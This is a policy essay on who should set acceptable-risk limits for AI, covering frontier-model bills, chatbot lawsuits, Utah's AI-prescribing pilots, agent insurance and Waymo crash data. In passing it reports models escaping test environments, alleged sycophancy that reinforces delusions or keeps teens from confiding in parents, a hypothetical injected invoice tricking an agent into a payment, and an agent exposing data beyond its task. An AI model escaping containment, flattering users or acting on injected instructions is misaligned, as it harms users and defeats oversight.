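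The model in the hospital example adds $10 million a year in expected damage, not counting the deaths. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and prevents half of the added attacks. It prevents $5 million a year in damage, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage through lawsuits, the safeguard saves the developer only $500,000 a year, and the developer makes more money by leaving it out.

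Making developers pay for all the damage would close that gap without a risk threshold. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harm as the backstop that would give other duties consequences. But liability works less well for the worst disasters. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that barely affects its decisions.

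In aviation and nuclear power, one party already sets the limit on risk and another calculates the risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. The manufacturer calculates the risk, and the authority decides whether to certify the aircraft. British nuclear operators prepare their own safety cases and must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation. An AI developer could likewise use its knowledge of its model to show that the model meets a limit somebody else chose.

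This arrangement can fail too. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's staff. After one crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed, a House committee later revealed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed within five months, bringing the total deaths to 346. A public limit protects people only if the authority checks compliance independently and acts when a company exceeds the limit.

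American supporters of federal rules mostly argue from experience. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and quotes Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites the failure to regulate social media. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), signed a letter with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asking Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

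The best evidence of expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The researchers invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and asked the 166 who took part how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56).

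Participants also opposed letting governments decide alone, though less strongly (−0.42). Of the five arrangements in the survey, they most supported panels of stakeholders, followed by governments and companies deciding together. Schuett and colleagues collected the answers in the autumn of 2024, before any of the American laws described above had passed. Most participants came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, who may be more inclined towards shared decisions than, say, engineers or voters.

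### Whether regulators know enough and can keep up

Regulators know less about a model than the company that built it, and they may have to judge a new one every few months. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would have to either approve models it had not properly examined, giving the public false reassurance, or hold up harmless ones, delaying useful products.

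Much of this objection concerns testing, not the choice of a limit. HSE's limit for the public has stood since 1988, though the plants it applies to have changed a great deal. A limit on the chance of 50 deaths would not need revising each time a company released a model, though the tests would. Evaluators inside the companies could see a model long before its release, which would also reduce the gap in knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five companies to cover.

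The objection still applies to the most capable models. If nobody could tell whether a model met the limit, the regulator would have to decide who bore the burden of proof. HSE and the American courts decided that question in opposite ways.

### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can benefit from strict rules because the costs fall more heavily on smaller rivals. If audits and paperwork cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Suspicion of the industry's motives isn't new. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models a few years ago.

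Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small companies. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act based its higher tiers on a company's AI development spending over 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The June federal draft would have started at $50 million in revenue, which would have protected smaller companies much less.

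The drawback of exempting small developers is that they may have weaker safeguards, and fifty deaths are just as bad if a small developer's model contributes to them. A better compromise would be to apply the same limit on harm to everyone but have the government pay for testing small developers' models.

Regulatory capture can also weaken a rule. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government act only against imminent disasters, which would suit any developer that wanted to avoid interference. Letting companies set the thresholds does not avoid this danger, because it gives them that influence directly. This is a reason for the regulator to publish its limit, its reasons and its contacts with industry.

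### Abuse of the power to refuse

A government that can refuse a release can use that power for purposes other than safety. It could favour a company whose owners support the president, or refuse to approve a model until it describes the government more kindly. Refusing a model also stops people from using it to speak, write and do research, so the harm from abuse would go well beyond one company's profits. Officials can also abuse the power by approving a dangerous model that belongs to a friend.

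The usual protections are written criteria, reasons for each decision, and a quick appeal to a court. Jacobs's office says the SAFE AI Act would combine strong oversight with due process. A numerical limit would add to these protections, because an official who must show that a model exceeds a published figure has less room for favouritism than one who may block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The lack of a stated probability is therefore a problem in both kinds of law. It leaves discretion with companies in California and could leave it with the Commerce Secretary under the SAFE AI Act.

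Uncertain risk estimates would weaken these protections, because an official could often find one to support either decision. If outside experts made the estimate and published their disagreements, this kind of selective use would be easier to detect. Limiting emergency orders to a few weeks, unless a court extended them, would also help. A wrongful refusal would then delay a company's release, whereas nobody can recall a downloadable model that was wrongly released.

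### Panels and public consultation

HSE argues that a decision about risk belongs partly to the people who bear it, and the same argument applies to AI. Ordinary consultation tends to miss these people, as it did when the FAA changed its launch limit. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their survey, open to anyone with an internet login, and received 45 contributions. Twelve participants stressed the role of expert assessment, and eight stressed public consultation. People with a professional interest have the time and a reason to respond, but a patient in the hospital network probably doesn't know that a consultation is happening.

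The stakeholder panels that experts favoured have a similar weakness, since their members normally represent organisations. Of six groups that might provide input on thresholds, the experts gave the general public the least support, below even AI companies. They were also less willing to base risk thresholds on people's preferences than on expert opinion or cost-benefit analysis.

Choosing panel members at random avoids relying on whoever turns up. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence about abortion, and their recommendations led to a referendum that changed the constitution. A panel on AI could hear from developers, security experts and people who had suffered attacks. It could decide, for example, whether a model's benefits justify one more hospital attack every 50 years, or only one every 5,000, without having to estimate any probabilities itself. Technical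 experts could then work out which abilities and safeguards would meet that limit, and a regulator could enforce it.

The way organisers word the risk would affect the result. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year is the same as a 1.4% chance over a 70-year life, but the second figure sounds much worse. Organisers would need to present the risk in several ways and publish the materials so that others could check for a slant. A national panel also can't represent everyone a model affects. A panel of thirty Californians and seventy people from elsewhere in the United States would leave out a patient in Kenya whose hospital faces the same attackers.

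Opinion polls are cheaper but give less useful answers. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe a poll for the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Such results give legislators a reason to act, but they don't show whether voters would tolerate one disaster in 500 years. A panel would have to answer that question, and a legislature could require the regulator either to adopt the panel's limit or to explain publicly why it chose another.

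## Individual users of chatbots and AI prescribing

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice or gets a prescription from an AI receives most of the benefit and runs most of the risk, unlike the patients in the hospital example, who never used the model that endangered them. This supports a looser limit, at least for adults who know what risks they are accepting. But today's limits have little to do with what users know. Chatbot companies decide how much risk their users run, and American courts usually review those decisions only after someone gets hurt. In Utah, a state regulator sets conditions for AI prescribing before the first patient signs up.

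### The lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states say OpenAI could foresee these harms and misled the public about its safety testing.

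OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, so the allegations may all concern earlier versions. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer them a safe version.

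Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. State AG Report's *Florida AG sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims* lists both consumer-protection and product-liability claims, including one that OpenAI failed to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction.

The earliest prominent case concerned Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was too dangerous. Kentucky sued the company the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an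 AI chatbot. By the time Kentucky sued, Character.AI had stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

In a product-liability case, a court typically asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented a foreseeable harm, or whether the company should have given a better warning. The design question resembles the one HSE asks under ALARP, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?", but it lacks ALARP's bias towards safety, and the injured person normally has to prove the case. Consumer-protection law is weaker where the charge is deception, because a company could answer that charge by describing its chatbot's dangers more candidly without making the chatbot safer.

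A settlement can change one company's product without setting a limit for other companies. In August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, but its competitors did not have to adopt them.

Until a court intervenes, the limit is whatever the company's own policy and software enforce. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. It also said its classifiers, the programs that score content for danger, had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. OpenAI chooses the threshold score at which protections start, and said it was adjusting that threshold.

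### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known figures on the scale of the problem come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three problems. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives these totals:

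| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people a week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Many of the people counted may not be in danger. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find most of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 users a week really show signs of suicidal planning and OpenAI's system finds 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. The total is 1.2 million, the same as the published figure, but 40% of those people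 were wrongly flagged.

Even a perfect count would not show how much harm ChatGPT caused, because some people consider suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's weekly figure is hard to compare with that yearly one. The yearly share of users showing signs would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. The published data therefore do not show whether ChatGPT's users are more distressed than the general public.

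Harm also depends on how the chatbot responds. OpenAI reported that its updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The remaining 9% cannot be multiplied by 1.2 million users to estimate the number of bad responses a week, because OpenAI chose test cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent normal use.

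For real conversations of this kind, OpenAI said only that substandard responses had fallen by 65%. If they fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 42,000 of the 1.2 million users could still get one each week, and if they fell from 1% to 0.35%, about 4,200 could. The company should publish the rate, since a reader cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable from the size of the improvement. The rate would still measure compliance with OpenAI's guidelines and not injuries, since some bad responses don't change what a person does next. It would also leave out any lives that good responses may save. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

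To measure the marginal risk, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar people with and without the chatbot, or with two versions of it. OpenAI could give each new safeguard to a random half of its users first, but it would still need health records to learn who came to harm, and collecting those would raise serious privacy problems.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the activity agrees. Doctronic has used such an agreement since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions. In October another company, Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions for acne.

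Nolla's system can prescribe only a short list of drugs that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may not prescribe pills, hormones or the strong acne drug isotretinoin. Under what the office calls "hard stops", it must also turn away or refer to a clinician anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

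Physicians supervise the system in three stages, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
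| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None stated |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if the system agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time, no serious adverse events occur, the system misses no hard stops, and the state approves in writing. The company may propose such benchmarks, but the regulators must approve them, and the state publishes the agreement.

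These numbers don't measure the probability of harm. Suppose 600 patients complete the first two stages without a serious adverse event. A common statistical rule divides three by the number of patients, which gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 1 in 200. One serious injury per 200 users would be unacceptable for an acne cream. Nolla would need about 30,000 patients without a serious adverse event to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

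The drug list therefore provides most of the protection. Doctors have prescribed these creams for decades, so the regulators already knew roughly how much harm a wrong prescription could do. Utah in effect limits the severity of harm first, then relaxes supervision as evidence about the system accumulates. This seems sensible for acne, but it would be much less reassuring for a drug with a fatal side effect, because a few hundred patients would be too few to detect it.

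If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The rule is practical for a small pilot but not for a national service. If 1 in 10,000 patients had such an event, there would be about a 6% chance of the first 600 patients triggering a full review. A service with a million patients would expect around 100 events, so it would be under full review almost permanently. To license such a service, a regulator would have to specify an acceptable rate.

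Utah's pilot with Doctronic was less orderly. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor and that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce responded the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. The state has since given a working group from the board a role in reviewing proposals.

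Regulators also tightened Doctronic's agreement. Originally, the system could have been allowed to renew every drug on its list without prior approval after 250 reviewed renewals of any kind, so simple cholesterol renewals could have qualified it to renew riskier drugs. The agreement now requires 250 reviewed renewals in each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

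Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewals patients requested from January to September. That is far too few to rule out rare harms. In slides, the State of Utah describes the system as overcautious and says clinicians agree with it as often as they agree with each other. But if doctors and the system make the same mistake because they see the same short questionnaire, measuring agreement won't detect it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argues that a renewal often requires someone to notice that a blood test is overdue or that the patient's condition has changed.

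A draft Utah law dated 24 November would define meaningful review more strictly than the pilots do. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Systems that worked like Nolla's in its second and third stages could therefore operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like the current one. No such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

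Utah's courts thus remain a second check, but juries may be unpredictable. In a study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, which was the same in every version. If no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, but if an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did. When the researchers added that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share fell to 49%.

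Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of AI prescribing. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that Utah can waive only its own rules and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

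### How much risk informed adults may accept

The case for letting adults accept more risk is strongest when they would otherwise get no care. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Suppose 1,000 adults want treatment for acne but only 400 can get an appointment. A doctor's prescription works for 80% of patients and an AI's for 70%. If regulators require the AI to match the doctor, 320 people get better and the 600 without appointments get no prescription. If regulators let those 600 use the AI, another 420 people get better.

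Adults also differ in what they want. Some would rather have a frank answer about a drug's side effects than a suggestion to see a doctor, and may be capable of using that answer well. A company that designs every response for its most vulnerable user makes the product worse for everyone else.

The main objection is that few users are informed. Nolla's patients give formal consent, but nobody can yet tell them how often its system causes serious harm. ChatGPT's users have even less to go on, since OpenAI has not published how often its responses in a crisis fall short. A user's judgement can also change after signing up. If the states are right that ChatGPT wins people's trust by agreeing with them, a long series of conversations could weaken the judgement that made the original choice meaningful. (What counts as a real choice is a larger question, which also arises for workers and bystanders.)

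Some of the harm also falls on people other than the user. Florida's complaint cites chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Even an acne prescription can affect other people, because clindamycin is an antibiotic and overusing antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread.

On balance, adults should be able to accept more risk from a system like Nolla's, which does one thing with well-understood drugs and is easy to stop using. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that people use for everything, including when they are least able to judge its advice. In either case, users can consent to a higher risk only for themselves, so their consent should not loosen the limit on harm to others.

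### Children and people in crisis

Children are less able than adults to judge or avoid a risk, and a parent who might decide for them usually does not see the conversation. This makes Arizona's allegation especially serious, because a chatbot that discouraged a teenager from confiding in a parent would keep information from the person best placed to notice a problem.

Nolla's medical adviser hopes to extend the acne service to patients aged 13 and over. Under the reasoning behind Utah's stages, the service should then start again with full physician review, because the first 600 patients will all have been adults. Enforcing an age limit also requires knowing the user's age. Nolla verifies its patients' identity, but a general chatbot that relies on what users tell it will admit some children.

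Limits for people in crisis are harder to apply than limits for children because an adult can be well one week and suicidal the next. These limits therefore have to depend on the conversation rather than the account. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently.

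Such measures should have a low trigger because someone shown a crisis line by mistake loses a few seconds, while someone the system misses may die. In the invented example, the system wrongly flags 480,000 people a week and misses 80,000 who show signs of suicidal planning. A company should accept many extra false alarms to reduce those misses, though it might reasonably refuse to do so when the risk is something like bad tax advice.

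A stricter limit should block dangerous responses, such as encouragement or practical help with self-harm, but still allow the chatbot to keep listening and to suggest human help. Some teenagers and suicidal adults have nobody else to talk to, and others will stop confiding in a chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number.

### The ban on nudification apps

A user's consent does not justify harm to someone else. "Nudification" apps, for example, turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images. According to the European Commission, an EU ban on these apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through the same July amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

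The ban on nudification apps sets the tolerated level of risk at zero, before any harm occurs and without an estimate of probability. American courts reached an awkward result when they applied a zero limit to a cosmetic dye that posed only a trivial risk. Nudification apps do not raise that problem, because making an image without the consent of the person in it is itself the harm, and the apps have almost no legitimate benefit to weigh against it. A 2026 Utah law instead lets people take action against someone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent, but only after the image exists.

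Zero is harder to achieve for general image models, which have many legitimate uses but can also be misused this way. If a million people try and a model's filter stops 99.9% of them, the other 1,000 still get their images. A regulator can demand a better filter, but unless it bans the model, it also has to decide how often the filter may fail.

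## Firms that deploy office agents and driverless taxis

A firm that deploys an AI system risks losing its own money, for example if an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, and harming other people, for example if a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. The firm's owners can decide how much of its money to risk, but they can't make that kind of choice for the cyclist, who gets nothing from the ride.

### Risk appetite and the office agent

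COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, defines an organisation's risk appetite as the types and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of value. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations should specify the amount and type of risk they may take in light of their objectives, but neither COSO nor ISO 31000 sets an amount.

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent access to its files and bank account to pay 20,000 invoices a year. The agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and each mistake costs the firm $500, so mistakes cost it $10,000 a year. If the agent saves $200,000 in staff time, the firm can reasonably accept the mistakes, and nobody outside the firm has grounds to object.

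Rare, large losses need a separate decision. Suppose there is also a 1 in 500 chance each year that a criminal hides instructions in an invoice and tricks the agent into paying out $5 million. The expected loss is again $10,000 a year, but a firm with $2 million in the bank would not survive the theft. It could cap the agent's payments at $50,000 a day and have a person approve anything more. A theft that went unnoticed for two days would cost at most $100,000. A firm with $500 million in the bank might sensibly choose a much higher cap.

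The US standards agency, NIST, also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST leaves this open because the acceptable level depends on the use and changes over time. It says firms should follow any existing legal or industry limits, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST says deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no figure for either.

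This is sensible for invoices, since no single figure could suit every firm. It works less well when other people bear the risk. NIST notes that the risk left after safeguards falls directly on users and communities, yet it defines tolerance only as the organisation's readiness to bear risk. In a related objection to a 2022 draft, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, asked NIST to address the conflict between organisations that want profits and societies in which people tolerate risk differently. NIST is now revising the framework.

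ISO 31000 has a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A firm with purely commercial objectives could therefore follow ISO 31000 and consider a cyclist's injury only for its effect on the business, such as a possible lawsuit.

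### What insurers will cover

Insurers can influence a firm's choices more than a voluntary framework does, because they decide which losses the firm must bear alone. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because no clause excluded them, an arrangement insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that this coverage is ending.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, and the other two are narrower. The key words in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) are "arising out of", and Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. The exclusions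 define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". Lyons describes a factory vision system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The system might produce no text or images, but an insurer could argue that each pass is a response.

The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The exclusion reportedly applies even when a policyholder fails to spot AI-made content from someone else (Carrier Management, 2026). In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt any of these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected insurers to adopt them quickly but thought some would charge a higher premium instead.

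Insurers worry most that one faulty model could cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays one claim a year on average, and more than five only about once in 1,700 years. If all the firms use the same model and it fails at all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year it fails. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but an insurer with $10 million in reserve would go bankrupt when the model failed.

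Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that most were clarifying their existing wording. The difficult cases involve an agent that misuses access the firm deliberately gave it. For example, a firm might let an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose sensitive data. This case involves no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers may also decide that an expensive decision by an agent that worked as designed is not a cyber loss. In the invoice example, the policy might then cover the $5 million theft but not a $5 million payment the agent made by mistake.

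Specialist insurers sell cover for such gaps. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. A customer's risk limit would then depend partly on what Harbor chose to block.

If a firm's insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the firm can still use AI but must bear those losses itself. That is fair enough for a mistaken payment, but general liability insurance also pays people the firm injures. If the firm loses that cover and can't pay them itself, they bear the loss for a decision they had no part in.

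### Customers who rely on a chatbot and staff who must use AI

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

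Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also said that another page of its website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most firms that let a chatbot answer customers.

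This kind of liability may still be too weak to make a firm fix its chatbot, just as a developer may leave out a safeguard if it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage. If wrong advice costs each customer $500 but only 1 in 50 makes a claim, the firm pays an average of $10 per customer.

Employers also have a duty to protect staff whom they tell to use AI. British employers must protect their workers, and members of the public whom the work may endanger, as far as is reasonably practicable, which is the duty behind ALARP. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a British warehouse's software sets a packing speed that injures workers' backs, the employer cannot escape the duty by blaming the software.

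In an office, the harm is more likely to come from the job of checking the AI's work. An employee who must check 400 AI-drafted letters in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. That workload could make the employee ill, and it makes the checking nearly useless as a safeguard. The employer should either give the employee more time or leave the check out of its risk estimate.

This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian while the employee who was supposed to supervise it was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the employee's distraction but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Prosecutors charged the employee, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

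### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a public standard for cars that drive without human supervision. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

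The second aim matters because the total number of crashes can rise even if each car is safer. If driverless taxis crashed half as often per mile as human drivers but were so cheap that people travelled three times as far by car, there would be 50% more crashes.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the draft principles. It defines the standard of a careful and competent driver mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The department considers such a driver safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, but the department said nobody had defined one that it could measure. It also worried that a stricter British rule would delay the safety benefits and depart from a draft UN regulation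 that uses the careful and competent standard. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. The problem is even greater for deaths. A 2022 EU regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of automated driving as an example of a limit. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one death per 200 million miles. By the rule of three used earlier for Nolla's patients, a company's vehicles would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they met the limit.

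European railways use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new transport system to pose no more total risk than the equivalent existing one. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight car occupants and two cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet would kill three occupants and four cyclists. Total deaths would fall from ten to seven, so the fleet would pass GAMAB even though cyclist deaths would double. Under the British draft, the increase in cyclist deaths would count against the fleet, because one of the draft's principles is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

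GAMAB becomes stricter over time, because each improvement raises the standard for the next system. This is the reverse of the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new AI model may be slightly riskier than the one before. GAMAB requires a comparable existing system, so it could work for driverless taxis or agents that pay invoices, but not for a model that gives people a new way to build a weapon.

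### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, offers the best evidence so far. The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities.

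The researchers had to make crashes by automated cars and human drivers comparable, because companies report even minor contact by a driverless car, while people often don't report small collisions. According to Carrier Management (2026), they examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of them to the police. These included 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human supervisor. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles that way, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. TechSpot reports that the human rate was 4.06.

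The result depends on the researchers' judgement about each crash, but even if they had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human one. The advantage varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The data end in 2024, and the study, *Rise of the machines*, says its results apply only to the vehicles it examined.

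Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo chose the method, but its staff have published it in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can check the data.

Waymo raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion, since American drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles at the national average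 rate.

Both comparisons use all human drivers as the baseline, including drunk ones, so neither directly tests the British standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and have 40% of all crashes. Everyone else's rate would then be 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68% to 50%. On those invented numbers, Waymo would still pass easily, but a company whose cars were only 20% safer than average would fail the British standard while satisfying GAMAB.

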